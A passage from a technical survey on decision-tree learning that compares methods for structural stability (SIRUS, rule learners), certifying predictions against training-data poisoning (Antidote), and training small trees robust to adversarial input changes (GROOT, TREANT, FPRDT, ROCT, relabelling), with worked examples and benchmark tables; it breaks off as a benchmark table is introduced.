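A better guide to stability in these data may be how clearly one feature leads at the root. The paper lists how often each feature took the root across all the trees:

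| Problem | Patients | Patients with the rarer outcome | Trees that share the most common root feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splenic injury | 35,954 | about 2,190 | 100% |
| Aortic balloon in trauma care | 10,000 | about 3,130 | 81% |
| Heart valve replacement | 2,148 | about 330 | 63% |
| Thrombosis | 21,549 | about 340 | 60% |
| Sarcoma | 930 | about 150 | 47% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | about 210 | 39% |

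The root is most consistent where the rarer outcome has thousands of cases, and least consistent where it has one or two hundred. Thrombosis has ten times as many patients as valve replacement but about as many cases of the rarer outcome, and its root is about as consistent. Breast cancer has the least consistent root, and is also the only problem in which the selected trees' average distance exceeded 5% of the maximum. Its features include near-copies, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, and near-copies produce near-ties.

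### Starting from the old tree

Someone who already has a tree in use can also update it instead of growing a new one. *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* (2024) proposes keep-regrow, which retains parts of the old tree and regrows others. Keep-regrow fell between full retraining and leaving the old tree alone on accuracy, number of nodes and similarity to the previous tree. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) finds a comparable trade-off between loss and stability for trees that predict numbers. An updated tree is easier to audit because people need to check only the parts that changed, but it may keep an early, poorly supported root split for years.

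### Trees, rule learners and linear models

Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, compared several kinds of readable model by the features they use. They trained CART and C4.5 trees, two rule learners (FOIL and CPAR) and three linear models (ordinary regression, ridge regression and the Lasso) on ten public data sets of 208 to 581,012 records. Five rounds of ten-fold cross-validation gave 50 models for each method and data set. They repeated the experiment with three methods that select features before training and three that rebalance the classes.

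Every feature was marked as used or unused in each of the 50 models, and the correlation between these marks was computed for every pair of models. Two models that each use four of ten features and have three in common get a correlation of 0.58. The measure does not reflect predictions, thresholds or the order of splits.

Linear models were the most stable, and decision trees were among the least. The order was nearly reversed for F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, with trees and rule learners at the top. Guidotti and Ruggieri conclude that stability and accuracy are conflicting objectives. More stable models also overfitted less, meaning that their F1 scores fell less from training to test records.

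The reported conflict between accuracy and stability is mainly a difference between kinds of model. Ridge and ordinary regression are stable by this measure because they are not sparse. They give almost every feature a nonzero weight, so the set of features they use can hardly change. The CART trees used default settings with no limit on depth. We therefore can't conclude from the negative correlation that a small tree has to become less accurate to become more stable.

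Their evidence on how size affects stability is mixed. Across all the experiments, stability had no clear relation to the share of features a model used. Without preprocessing, models that used more features were more stable. But selecting features before training made every kind of model more stable, perhaps because it removed redundant features that could replace one another.

They also varied C4.5's stopping rule, from a minimum of two records per node to half the data set, and found that smaller trees varied less in their number of nodes. This is partly because trees that average five nodes have little room to vary in size. The number of nodes also doesn't show which features a tree uses. The two trees in the example with features A to D have the same number of nodes but no features in common.

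### A rule learner built for stability

SIRUS, the algorithm of Bénard and colleagues, deals with near-ties by keeping rules that appear often across many trees. It first restricts every numerical threshold to one of nine cut points that divide the training values into tenths, because two samples would otherwise almost never produce exactly the same threshold, and their rules would almost never match. It then grows a random forest of several thousand trees and counts how many trees contain each path from the root to a node. Paths that appear in more than a share *p*₀ of the trees become rules, unless more frequent rules make them redundant.

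Each tree in the forest is trained on a random sample of the records, and each split considers a random subset of the features, so nearly tied features each appear at the root of some trees. If feature A is at the root in 26% of the trees and feature B in 24%, a small change in the data may swap the two figures, but both rules stay in the model as long as *p*₀ is well below 24%. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) supports the random choice of features with a theorem. Smaller subsets give a stronger stability guarantee, but the guarantee is an improvement only for shallow trees, because changes accumulate along a path.

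Bénard and colleagues prove that with enough data, two independent samples lead to the same list of rules. The theorem excludes values of the cutoff *p*₀ that exactly equal some rule's frequency in the population, because that rule would keep entering and leaving the list. Near-ties can still change the list, but each one affects a single rule instead of a whole subtree.

SIRUS makes each prediction by averaging the percentages from all its rules, so the result is not a rule list in the sense used so far. On records of 887 Titanic passengers, it returned seven rules, such as "if male, 19% survive, otherwise 74%". For a first-class woman who paid more than £10.50 and travelled without parents or children, the average is 64%, although one of the seven rules gives a survival rate of 95% for first- and second-class women. Averaging makes the model more stable, but a reader can no longer trace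 a prediction to a single rule.

Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with six other methods on 19 public data sets. They defined stability as twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in two models, averaged over pairs of models from ten-fold cross-validation. To make the comparison fair, they used the same cut points for every method when measuring stability. The averages of their results are:

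| Method | Rules | Stability | Error (1 − AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER (greedy rule list) | 5 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| BRL (Bayesian rule list, 18 data sets) | 6 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| CART (nodes turned into rules) | 9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| RuleFit (rules from boosted trees) | 23 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| CBA (rules from frequent patterns) | 30 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Node harvest (rules from a forest) | 30 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

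SIRUS was the most stable on average and more accurate than CART, so stability and accuracy need not conflict when the learner can combine rules. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) reports a similar result for a version of SIRUS that predicts numbers.

The number of rules is a poor guide to stability. RIPPER and BRL produce lists of nearly the same length and have the same average error, but BRL's lists share about twice as many rules from one training set to the next. BRL builds its list from patterns that occur often in the data, while RIPPER adds rules greedily. Stability depends just as much on the data. CART averaged two rules on both the congressional voting data and the hepatitis data. Its stability was 1.00 on the voting data, where its error was 0.06, and 0.26 on the hepatitis data, where its error was 0.48, barely better than chance.

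### When predictions hold and structures don't

Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, separates two reasons why a tree's predicted probability for a person can change when the training labels are drawn again from the same population. The tree may keep its splits while the share of "yes" labels in the person's leaf changes, or the splits themselves may change. With fixed splits, the variance of the predicted probability is

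$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

for a leaf with *n* records and a true "yes" rate of *p*. With *p* = 0.7, the prediction typically moves by about 6 percentage points if the leaf has 50 records, and by about 20 points if it has five. Small trees have an advantage here, since fewer leaves mean more records in each.

In Cavus's experiments on credit data, however, changes in the splits were the main source of variation, and on some data sets they contributed over 15 times as much as changes within leaves. Cavus also says that very small trees are less stable than deeper ones, but bases this on the 1/*v* bound discussed earlier, which assumes fixed splits. Cavus suggests using the measured variation to decide when a model should abstain. On the most stable groups of applicants, this raised recall (the share of actual positives the model finds) from 92% to 100%.

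Predictions can also become more consistent while the trees remain as different as before. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated or a Property*, ran a tree-based optimiser 20 times on each of 127 software-engineering problems, such as finding good configuration settings. With different random seeds, the optimiser chose different records to label. Under the default settings, the 20 runs' predictions were similar enough to count as agreement on only 364 of 12,700 test cases (3%). After changes to the number of labels, the minimum leaf size and the way of scoring splits, the runs agreed on 1,740 cases (14%). The recommendations also improved, but the trees' structures were as diverse as before.

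These are optimisation problems with at most 200 labelled records, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary classifiers. One detail relevant to sparsity is that Rayegan and colleagues dropped feature selection from their study because it made the predictions less stable, whereas Guidotti and Ruggieri found that it made the set of features more stable. These findings can both be true because, with fewer features to choose from, models overlap more, but each prediction depends more heavily on any one feature. Rayegan and colleagues give the same explanation for their result.

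### Certifying a prediction against changed training data

Retraining a tree 20 or 50 times shows only how it changed on those particular samples. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) instead prove that removing up to *n* training records cannot change the prediction for a given input. They want to guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false records to the training set. If the prediction stays the same whichever *n* records we remove, then *n* false records can't have determined it.

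The introductory example for the tool Antidote has 13 training records with one numerical feature. A one-split tree sends the nine records with values up to 10 to the left leaf, seven white and two black, and the other four to the right. Antidote uses ranges to check that the input 5 stays "white" after the removal of up to two records, which avoids growing all 92 possible trees. The same split remains the best whichever records are removed. In the left leaf, the share of white records is lowest if two white records are removed, at 5/7 or 71%, and highest if both black records are removed, at 100%. The whole range is above 50%, so the prediction is certain to stay "white".

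For deeper trees, Antidote repeats this along the path the input takes. When several splits could be the best, depending on which records are missing, it follows all of them. It never has to represent the whole tree, and it can certify a prediction even when the rules behind it change.

Drews and colleagues tested whether removing training examples could change the predictions of greedy trees of depth one to four, using small medical and flower data sets and images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. With 13,007 training images and trees of depth two, they proved for 38 of 100 test images that removing any 64 training images, about 0.5%, would not change the prediction. Checking this for a single test image by retraining on every reduced data set would take more than 10¹⁷⁴ retrainings. So even a learner known to be unstable makes many predictions that removing this much data cannot change.

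The other 62 images may still be stable, because Antidote's ranges are sometimes wider than the true ranges and some runs exceed the limits on time or memory. Both problems get worse with depth. In one comparison, the average time per image rose from 0.3 seconds at depth one to 933 seconds at depth four. Smaller trees are therefore easier to certify, which helps anyone who needs a guarantee, but the number of certificates can't show whether smaller trees are more stable.

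A deeper tree can also be more stable. On the iris flower data, Antidote could prove almost no predictions stable at depth one, because one of the two leaves held two species in equal numbers and removing a single record could change that leaf's prediction. A second level of splits separated the two species and made the predictions more stable.

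## Training small trees against adversarial examples

Antidote's certificates cover changes to the training data but not to the input of a finished tree. Neither greedy nor optimal training normally accounts for somebody altering that input. Demirören (2025), in *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, gives the example of an insurer that uses a tree to decide whether to cover a car accident. The tree approves cover if the driver's blood alcohol level was at most 0.05, the legal limit. Many drivers in accidents may be just above the limit, and a slightly falsified reading would get them covered. A threshold of 0.03 makes this harder but denies cover to honest drivers with a reading of 0.04.

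Robust training weighs such errors against each other by including the attacker in the objective. If *S*(*x*) is the set of records that an attacker can make out of *x*, the aim is to find the tree *T* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{z\in S(x_i)}\ [\,T(z)\neq y_i\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. The attacker picks the alteration *z* after seeing the tree, and the learner looks for the tree with the lowest error against this attacker. The objective is the adversarial error on the training data, which is one minus the adversarial accuracy. An altered record keeps its original label, as in the constant-in-the-ball reading.

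The scorecard algorithm of Moshkovitz and colleagues can shift every training example in the harmful direction before training, because a higher value of a feature always favours the same label. In a tree, a higher value can lead to "yes" on one branch and "no" on another, so the harmful direction is unknown until the tree is built.

### Scoring a split by its worst case

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps CART's greedy procedure but changes how it scores a split. If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, only records within ε of the threshold can cross it. The method scores each split as if the attacker had already moved these records in the most damaging way.

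Their illustration has ten points and two possible splits. The first split classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can make every prediction wrong. The second classifies only seven correctly, but it still gets seven right after any alteration within the attacker's budget.

The same thing can happen with CART's own score, Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the labels are on each side of a split. Suppose a node has 20 card payments, ten honest and ten fraudulent. The score is the sum of 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*) over the two sides, divided by 20, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of honest and fraudulent payments on a side. Lower scores are better, and an uninformative split scores 0.5. Split A has four fraudulent payments just to the right of its threshold, within the attacker's reach. Split B has no payments near its threshold.

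| | Left (honest, fraud) | Right (honest, fraud) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A, no attack | 8, 1 | 2, 9 | 0.25 |
| Split A, four frauds moved left | 8, 5 | 2, 5 | 0.45 |
| Split B, with or without an attack | 7, 2 | 3, 8 | 0.37 |

CART chooses A because its Gini impurity is 0.25, lower than B's 0.37. An attack can raise A's impurity to 0.45 but leaves B's at 0.37, so a learner that minimizes worst-case impurity chooses B. If each side predicts its more common label, A makes three errors without an attack and seven with one, while B makes five either way.

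Moving only some of the records within reach can do more damage than moving all of them. Suppose all nine frauds on the right of split A were within reach. Moving all nine would leave only two honest payments on the right, so the split would still be informative, with a score of 0.44. Moving only seven would leave eight of each kind on the left and two of each kind on the right, making the split useless, with a score of 0.5.

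Chen and colleagues use information gain instead of Gini impurity. They consider finding the exact worst case for every possible threshold to be too much computation, so they approximate it by making the share of each label that goes left as equal as possible. In split A, 80% of the honest payments go left, and the attacker can raise the share of frauds that go left from 10% to 50% by moving the four movable frauds.

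They also suggest that thresholds chosen by worst-case scores should be less sensitive to random noise in the training set, because these scores favour thresholds with few records nearby. Lower sensitivity would also help structural stability, but they offer it only as a possible reason why some of their robust trees were more accurate, and did not measure how much the trees change on retraining.

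### Four greedy methods and their attackers

Chen and colleagues use a second, rougher approximation for boosted trees, which are large ensembles. It considers four cases: no record moves, all movable records go left, all go right, or all swap sides. With nine movable fraud records on the right, it would compare moving none with moving all nine and miss the worse case of moving seven.

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, introduced GROOT, which replaces the search with a formula. When only the frauds can move, the worst number to have on the left, out of those that can reach both sides, is

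$$x' = \frac{L_0(R_1+I_1)-L_1R_0}{L_0+R_0}$$

*L*₀ and *R*₀ are the numbers of honest payments on each side, *L*₁ and *R*₁ are the numbers of frauds that cannot change sides, and *I*₁ is the number of movable frauds. With nine movable frauds, this gives (8 × 9 − 1 × 2)/10 = 7, as above. With four, the formula still gives 7, so the attacker moves all four. If both labels can move, many combinations are equally bad, and GROOT picks one that moves as few records as possible. Computing the formula takes the same time however many records are near the threshold, so GROOT is much faster than earlier methods.

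GROOT can also model a more realistic attacker. For each feature, the user can specify whether the attacker may raise it, lower it, change it by a limited amount in each direction, or not change it at all, and can restrict the attack to one label, such as fraud. Another setting, ρ, is the share of movable records that actually move. In the payment example, splits A and B tie at ρ = 0.5, because moving two of the four frauds gives A a score of 0.37, the same as B's. GROOT would choose A if ρ were lower and B if it were higher.

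TREANT (Calzavara et al., 2020) lets the user describe the attacker with rules and a budget. For example, a rule might let an applicant overstate income by up to $5,000 at a cost of 1, and the budget might limit the total cost to 2. TREANT works out the possible attacks in advance and uses a numerical solver to find the split with the lowest loss under attack. *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models* (Vos, 2020) explains that TREANT also enforces "attack invariance", which ensures that a tree does not become less robust as it grows. These features make TREANT slow, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules.

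*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) points out a weakness in the worst-case scores used by Chen and colleagues and by GROOT. Both scores assign each movable record to one side of the split before the leaves get their labels, whereas a real attacker sees the labels before choosing where to move a record.

Six records with a single feature *x* show the difference. One "no" record is at 0.20, two "yes" records are at 0.42 and 0.46, and three more "no" records are at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The attacker can change *x* by up to 0.1, so both "yes" records can end up on either side of a threshold at 0.5. GROOT's formula puts one of them on each side, which leaves a tie on the left and a three-to-one majority for "no" on the right. If the tie goes to "yes", the formula gives two errors, because the "no" record at 0.20 and the "yes" record on the right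 are misclassified. But a real attacker can push both "yes" records to the right, which makes three errors.

Guo and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case Gini score amounts to minimising a lower bound on the squared loss under attack. A tree can therefore have a good score and still do badly against a real attacker. Their method, FPRDT, counts adversarial errors directly. For each record, it tracks how many reachable leaves, anywhere in the tree, give the wrong label. If another leaf already gets a record wrong, that record is not counted against a new split. FPRDT tries all four ways of labelling the two new leaves and accepts the split only if the total number of adversarial errors falls.

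For the six records, a single leaf that predicts "no" makes two adversarial errors. Splitting at 0.5 can't reduce this number, whatever labels the leaves have, so FPRDT rejects that split. Splitting at 0.6 leaves one error, and splitting the left side again at 0.31 removes it.

### XOR-shaped data

FPRDT considers all the leaves when it chooses a split, but it chooses one split at a time and never revises earlier ones. This leads to the same failure as in the example at the start with two yes-or-no features, a pattern known as XOR. For example, 100 records might form four clusters, one in each corner of a square, with "yes" in two opposite corners and "no" in the other two. If the gaps between the clusters are wide enough, a tree of depth two with both thresholds in the middle classifies every record correctly, even under attack.

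A greedy learner has no reason to make the first split in the middle. That split leaves 25 "yes" and 25 "no" records on each side, so its Gini score is 0.5, the same as with no split. A split near the edge that cuts off three "yes" records, out of reach of the others, scores 0.485, so the learner chooses it. With a depth limit of two, each side can then be split only once more. That is not enough to separate the remaining clusters, and the tree classifies only about half of the records correctly.

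*Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) shows this failure for GROOT and TREANT on artificial data. CART fails in the same way without worst-case scoring, so the scoring doesn't cause the failure, but it doesn't fix it either. In the paper's tests on real data, GROOT usually came close to the best possible training result, so the artificial example proves only that greedy methods aren't guaranteed to do so.

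### One minimisation for the whole tree

The method that Vos and Verwer propose instead, ROCT, chooses all the splits and labels of a tree together. The objective seems to require two nested searches, one for the best tree and one for the best attack on every tree considered. ROCT avoids the second. An attacker can alter a record in infinitely many ways, but all alterations that lead to the same leaf get the same prediction, so only the set of reachable leaves matters. With 0–1 loss, where every error counts as 1, the attacker succeeds if at least one reachable leaf has the wrong label. The objective becomes

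$$\min_T\ \sum_{i}\ \bigvee_{t\,\in\,\text{leaves reachable from }x_i}[\,c_t\neq y_i\,]$$

where *c*ₜ is the label of leaf *t* and the large ∨ means "or". This is a single minimisation with logical conditions, which general-purpose solvers can handle.

ROCT uses five kinds of variable:

- *a*ⱼₘ is 1 if node *m* tests feature *j*. Exactly one of these is 1 at each node.
- *b*ₘ is the threshold at node *m*.
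- *s*ᵢₘ₀ and *s*ᵢₘ₁ are 1 if the attacker can send record *i* to the left or to the right at node *m*. Both can be 1.
- *c*ₜ is the label of leaf *t*.
- *e*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker can make the tree misclassify record *i*.

The attacker can lower the features of a record by up to Δˡ and raise them by up to Δʳ, with separate limits for each feature. Two constraints determine where the record can go:

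$$(x_i-\Delta^l)\cdot a_m\le b_m \Rightarrow s_{im0}=1$$
$$(x_i+\Delta^r)\cdot a_m> b_m \Rightarrow s_{im1}=1$$

Multiplying by *a*ₘ picks out the feature that node *m* tests. The first constraint therefore means that the record can go left if the lowest value the attacker can give this feature is at or below the threshold. A third constraint sets *e*ᵢ to 1 if the record can take every turn on the path to some leaf with the wrong label. The solver minimises the sum of the *e*ᵢ. No constraint is needed to set the *s* variables to 0, because setting one to 1 unnecessarily can only add errors.

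Vos and Verwer illustrate this with three records, A = (0.2, 0.2), B = (0.5, 0.8) and C = (0.8, 0.3), and an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2. A is labelled "no" and the others "yes". A tree of depth one that splits the first feature at 0.5 sends A left and C right whatever the attacker does. But the attacker can move B anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 on this feature, and so into the left leaf, which predicts "no". The tree therefore makes one adversarial error. A tree of depth two can first predict "yes" for any record above 0.55 on the second feature, which always includes B, and then separate A from C at 0.5 on the first. This tree makes no adversarial errors, so the depth limit caused the loss of robustness in this case.

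The constraints work because the attacker has a separate limit for each feature. If the limit were one flip in total, a record might be able to pass either of two tests on a path but not both, and ROCT would wrongly count the leaf as reachable. ROCT is therefore unsuited to the attacks in the theorem on rule lists, where the attacker may flip any feature but only a few in total. It would also protect the tree against attacks that can't happen, making the tree less accurate.

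### Solvers for ROCT

One version of ROCT is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. Its thresholds can be continuous. Another version uses maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), where every variable is true or false. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy all "hard" conditions and as many "soft" ones as it can. The hard conditions describe the tree and the paths, and each record has one soft condition, that *e*ᵢ is false. Each threshold becomes a chain of true-or-false variables, one for each possible value.

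The choice of solver matters when time is short. Vos and Verwer tried two MaxSAT algorithms. One starts with a poor tree and improves it, so a user can stop it at any time and keep the best tree so far. The other starts by requiring every soft condition to hold, then relaxes as few as possible, so it has no tree to return until it finishes. The integer program can start from a tree built by GROOT.

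All versions take exponential time in the worst case, and in the published tests the solver proved trees optimal on most data sets only up to depth two. *Robust OCTs* (Lek, 2022) reports a faster formulation and extends ROCT to more than two classes and to numerical predictions.

Demirören's RobTree minimises the same objective by searching through trees of depth two, without a general-purpose solver. It needs to consider only half as many thresholds as ROCT. An attacker can move each record within a range of values on a feature, and Demirören proves that only the upper ends of these ranges need to be candidates. If we lower a threshold to the next upper end, we cross no other upper end on the way, so any record that can now reach both sides could already do so. In the example with A, B and C, the threshold can move from 0.5 down to 0.4, the highest value A can reach, without changing which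 leaves any record can reach. This puts the threshold at the limit of the attacker's reach, which is a poor choice for new records. ROCT instead moves its thresholds to the middle of the available gap after solving.

### Optimal trees for distribution shift

Nathan Justin and colleagues also use the name "optimal robust classification trees", but their trees address distribution shift. Demirören describes the method as a defence against noise and random perturbations rather than against an adversary. According to Lek, it is a robust variant of a formulation that treats the paths through a tree as flows through a network. This formulation is much faster than the original integer programs for optimal trees, but it accepts only yes-or-no features, so the user has to bin numeric features first, which either loses information or makes the tree larger.

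The two kinds of protection are not interchangeable. If careless data entry would move 5% of a county's records across the threshold of a one-split tree, the tree's accuracy can fall by at most five percentage points. If 40% of the records are close enough to the threshold for an attacker to move them across, adversarial accuracy can be far lower. ROCT counts each of these records as an error if crossing the threshold would give it the wrong prediction, however unlikely it is that anyone would attack them all. A county worried about typing errors would give up accuracy for protection it doesn't need if it used ROCT.

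### A ceiling for every classifier

Some adversarial errors are unavoidable. If the attacker can turn a "yes" record and a "no" record into the same altered record, any classifier will misclassify at least one of them.

If ten records include two conflicting pairs with no record in common, every classifier makes at least two errors, so adversarial accuracy can't exceed 80%. The pairs must be separate because one error can resolve every conflict that involves the same record. If one "yes" record conflicts with three "no" records, for example, a classifier can resolve all three conflicts by misclassifying the "yes" record.

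The general rule is to draw a graph with the "yes" records on one side and the "no" records on the other, and a line between any two whose regions overlap. The largest number of lines that share no record, called a maximum matching, is the minimum number of errors. With *m* lines in this matching and *n* records, Vos and Verwer get

$$\text{adversarial accuracy}\le 1-\frac{m}{n}$$

No better limit is possible if the classifier can be as large as we like. By Kőnig's theorem, *m* is also the size of the minimum vertex cover in such a two-sided graph, which is the smallest set of records that touches every line. Once we set these *m* records aside, no regions with different labels overlap, so a large enough classifier can get all the remaining records right. A small tree may get far fewer right.

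The calculation also works without an attacker. The 852 identical records in the coarse Broward data contain 310 separate pairs with different labels, so no classifier can get more than 542 of these records right, or 64%. As the attacker's budget grows, the ceiling falls until it equals the share of the more common label. No classifier can then do better than always predicting that label, so we learn very little from testing robust training at such a budget. Vos and Verwer chose budgets for their tests that put the ceiling a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way down to this level.

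### Changing only the labels

A similar graph can improve a tree that someone has already trained. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, keep every split and look for the leaf labels that give the highest adversarial accuracy. With 20 leaves there are over a million ways to label a tree, but their method doesn't have to try them all:

1. For each record, find all the leaves to which the attacker can send it.
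2. Connect two records with different labels if they can reach the same leaf.
3. Find the smallest set of records that touches every connection, and set these records aside.
4. Label a leaf "no" if any remaining "no" record can reach it, and "yes" otherwise.

After step 3, no two remaining records with different labels can reach the same leaf, so step 4 classifies all the remaining records correctly. Setting aside fewer records would have left at least one such pair. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of records and leaves.

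To see this at work, take the six records from before and add a second feature, *z*, equal to 0.1 for all six. Then add four "yes" records with *z* = 0.9 and *x* = 0.85, which makes ten. The attacker can still change each feature by up to 0.1. Suppose training has produced this tree:

```
z > 0.5?
├─ yes: predict yes
└─ no:  x > 0.5?
        ├─ no:  predict yes
        └─ yes: predict no
```

| Leaf | Records that can reach it | Old label | New label |
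|---|---|---|---|
| *z* > 0.5 | Four "yes" | yes | yes |
| *z* ≤ 0.5, *x* ≤ 0.5 | "No" at 0.20, "yes" at 0.42 and 0.46 | yes | no |
| *z* ≤ 0.5, *x* > 0.5 | "Yes" at 0.42 and 0.46, three "no" | no | no |

The "yes" records at 0.42 and 0.46 each share a leaf with all four "no" records, which makes eight connections. Setting aside these two records removes all eight connections, and both lower leaves then become "no". Adversarial accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, while clean accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

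The lower split is now pointless, so we can remove it, leaving a tree with two leaves. Relabelling never adds leaves and often lets some of them merge, so Vos and Verwer also regard it as a form of pruning. Unlike ordinary pruning, which removes splits that do too little for clean accuracy, relabelling removes splits whose benefit disappears under attack.

But relabelling can't move a threshold. In this example, no regions with different labels overlap, so the ceiling is 100%. Moving the threshold on *x* from 0.5 to 0.6 would give 90% with the same three leaves and their old labels, and a fourth leaf with a threshold at 0.31 would give 100%. Relabelling can never take a tree above the ceiling, because two records whose regions overlap can always reach a common leaf.

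Vos and Verwer also tried using the matching to choose splits during training. They scored each candidate split by the number of errors that would remain after the best relabelling of the whole tree. Unlike scoring each split by itself, this method accounts for the rest of the tree, but it took more than an hour on 2,000 records.

### What limits the size of the tree

The methods differ more in how they treat the attacker than in how they keep the tree small:

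| Method | What it minimises | What limits size | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, single tree | Worst-case score of each split | Depth | Change every feature by up to ε |
| Chen and colleagues, boosted trees | Approximate worst-case loss, plus a penalty per leaf | Depth, number of trees and the leaf penalty | Change every feature by up to ε |
| TREANT | Loss under attack, one split at a time | Depth | Follow the user's rules within a total budget |
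| GROOT | Worst-case Gini impurity of each split | Depth | Change each feature within its own limits, for one label or both |
| FPRDT | Adversarial errors over all leaves, one split at a time | Each split must remove an error; minimum number of records per leaf | Change every feature by up to ε |
| ROCT | Adversarial errors of the whole tree | Depth, fixed in advance | Change each feature within its own limits |
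| RobTree | Adversarial errors of the whole tree | Depth of two | Change each feature within its own limits |
| Relabelling | Adversarial errors, with the splits fixed | The existing tree | Make any alterations the user lists |

None of these methods limits the number of distinct features in the tree. Most limit depth, which is a loose constraint. Vos treats trees of depth five as readable, but such a tree can have 32 leaves and 31 different features. FPRDT's rule that a split must remove at least one error is looser still, since it allows another leaf for correcting one record out of thousands.

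The table also matters for yes-or-no features. If these are coded as 0 and 1 with a threshold halfway between, an ε below 0.5 can't flip any of them, while a larger ε lets the attacker flip all of them at once. GROOT and ROCT partly address this by letting users mark some features as fixed and others as free. Among the single-tree methods, only TREANT and relabelling can represent an attacker who may flip any feature but not many at once, and relabelling can't change a tree's existing splits. An older method by Alex Kantchelian and colleagues also limits the number of altered features, but Vos and Verwer note that it works only for ensembles.

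### Combining a leaf penalty with adversarial error

The obvious way to train a tree that is both sparse and robust is to replace the ordinary error in the objective of Hu and colleagues with the adversarial error:

$$\text{adversarial error}(T)+\lambda H(T)$$

*H*(*T*) is again the number of leaves. In the example with ten records, the four-leaf tree has an objective of 4λ and the two-leaf tree has 0.2 + 2λ, so the solver returns the two-leaf tree when λ exceeds 0.1. The penalty still caps the tree's size in advance, as it does without an attacker, because no attack affects a tree that always predicts the more common label.

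Two searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no learner of optimal trees with this objective. The closest recent work is RobTree, from June 2025, which has no leaf penalty. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, from July 2025, compares existing methods, mostly for ensembles, and looks for more efficient ways to choose the perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues built a greedy version by modifying XGBoost and keeping its penalty per leaf. Boosting for a single round would produce one tree trained with a worst-case score and a leaf penalty, but the smallest boosted model in their experiments has four trees.

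One obstacle is that solvers for sparse trees rely on a shortcut that an attacker invalidates. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes this shortcut as the key insight behind branch and bound: once we fix a split, the best tree below it consists of the best subtree for the records on the left and the best subtree for those on the right, so the solver can work on each side separately and store the results for later use.

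This fails under attack because a leaf's best label can depend on the predictions on the other side of the split, so a solver can't use a stored answer. In the tree with the threshold at *x* = 0.5, the leaf for *x* ≤ 0.5 should predict "yes" if considered separately, since two "yes" records and one "no" can reach it. But the attacker can send both "yes" records to the other leaf, which predicts "no", so the tree misclassifies them whatever the first leaf predicts. The first leaf should therefore predict "no" to classify the record at 0.20 correctly.

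Demirören says RobTree can't use stored results because of this dependence, and has the search try all 16 ways of labelling the four leaves. RobTree can still rule out many trees early. For a range of possible root thresholds, it leaves out the records within that range and ignores the attacker's ability to move the others across the root. The two sides are then independent, and the sum of their errors is a lower bound on the true number of errors.

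The obstacle does not apply to ROCT, which never treats the two sides separately. ROCT takes its notation from Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn's integer program for ordinary optimal trees. According to Lek, that program already penalises each split. Restoring the penalty in ROCT looks straightforward in theory, but it would not make the solver faster.

Robust training is less developed for rule lists than for trees. One arXiv search for robust rule lists over the same period led to the theorem of Hsu and colleagues and their experiments with attacks on sparse trees, but neither involves training against an attacker. One search is not enough to conclude that no robust learner for rule lists exists, and it did not cover rule sets, whose rules are unordered. Someone who needs rules now can train a robust tree and turn each path into a rule. A tree of depth two becomes at most four rules with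 two conditions each, and its adversarial accuracy is unchanged because every input gets the same prediction.

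## What robustness costs in published benchmarks

Robust training can lower clean accuracy, and robust trees may need more leaves and more computing time. Limiting a model's size can lower its adversarial accuracy. Few published experiments measure all of these effects, and a single figure for "the cost of robustness" often combines several of them.

### Four costs

| Cost | What one compares | What has to stay the same |
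|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy lost to robust training | An ordinary and a robust tree, on unaltered records | The size limit |
| Adversarial accuracy lost to the size limit | Robust trees with and without the limit, on altered records | The perturbation budget |
| Extra leaves or depth | The sizes of an ordinary and a robust tree | The method of choosing the size |
| Computing time | The time to train a tree and to check its robustness | The data and the computer |

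The gap between a small robust tree and the ceiling for its data set may look like the price of the size limit, but it includes other losses. Suppose the ceiling is 90% and a solver looks for a tree of depth three:

| | Adversarial accuracy | Loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, training records | 90% | | |
| Best tree of depth three, training records | 85% | 5 | Size limit |
| Tree found before time ran out, training records | 82% | 3 | Incomplete search |
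| The same tree, new records | 75% | 7 | Overfitting |

The size limit accounts for only five of the 15 percentage points in the gap. A deeper tree might reach 90% accuracy on the training records but only 72% on new ones, in which case the limit improves accuracy on new records by three points.

### Optimal and greedy robust trees on eight data sets

In the ROCT paper, Vos and Verwer compared single trees from ordinary training, TREANT, GROOT and six versions of ROCT. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change all features by up to ε each, using three values of ε per data set. They trained on 80% of the records, chose the maximum depth by cross-validation and gave each method 30 minutes per run on one processor core.

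The table shows test results for the version of ROCT with the highest average, an integer program that starts from GROOT's tree. Each cell lists the results for the three budgets in order. The ceilings are approximate because they follow from the rule for choosing budgets, and they are too high where identical records have different labels.

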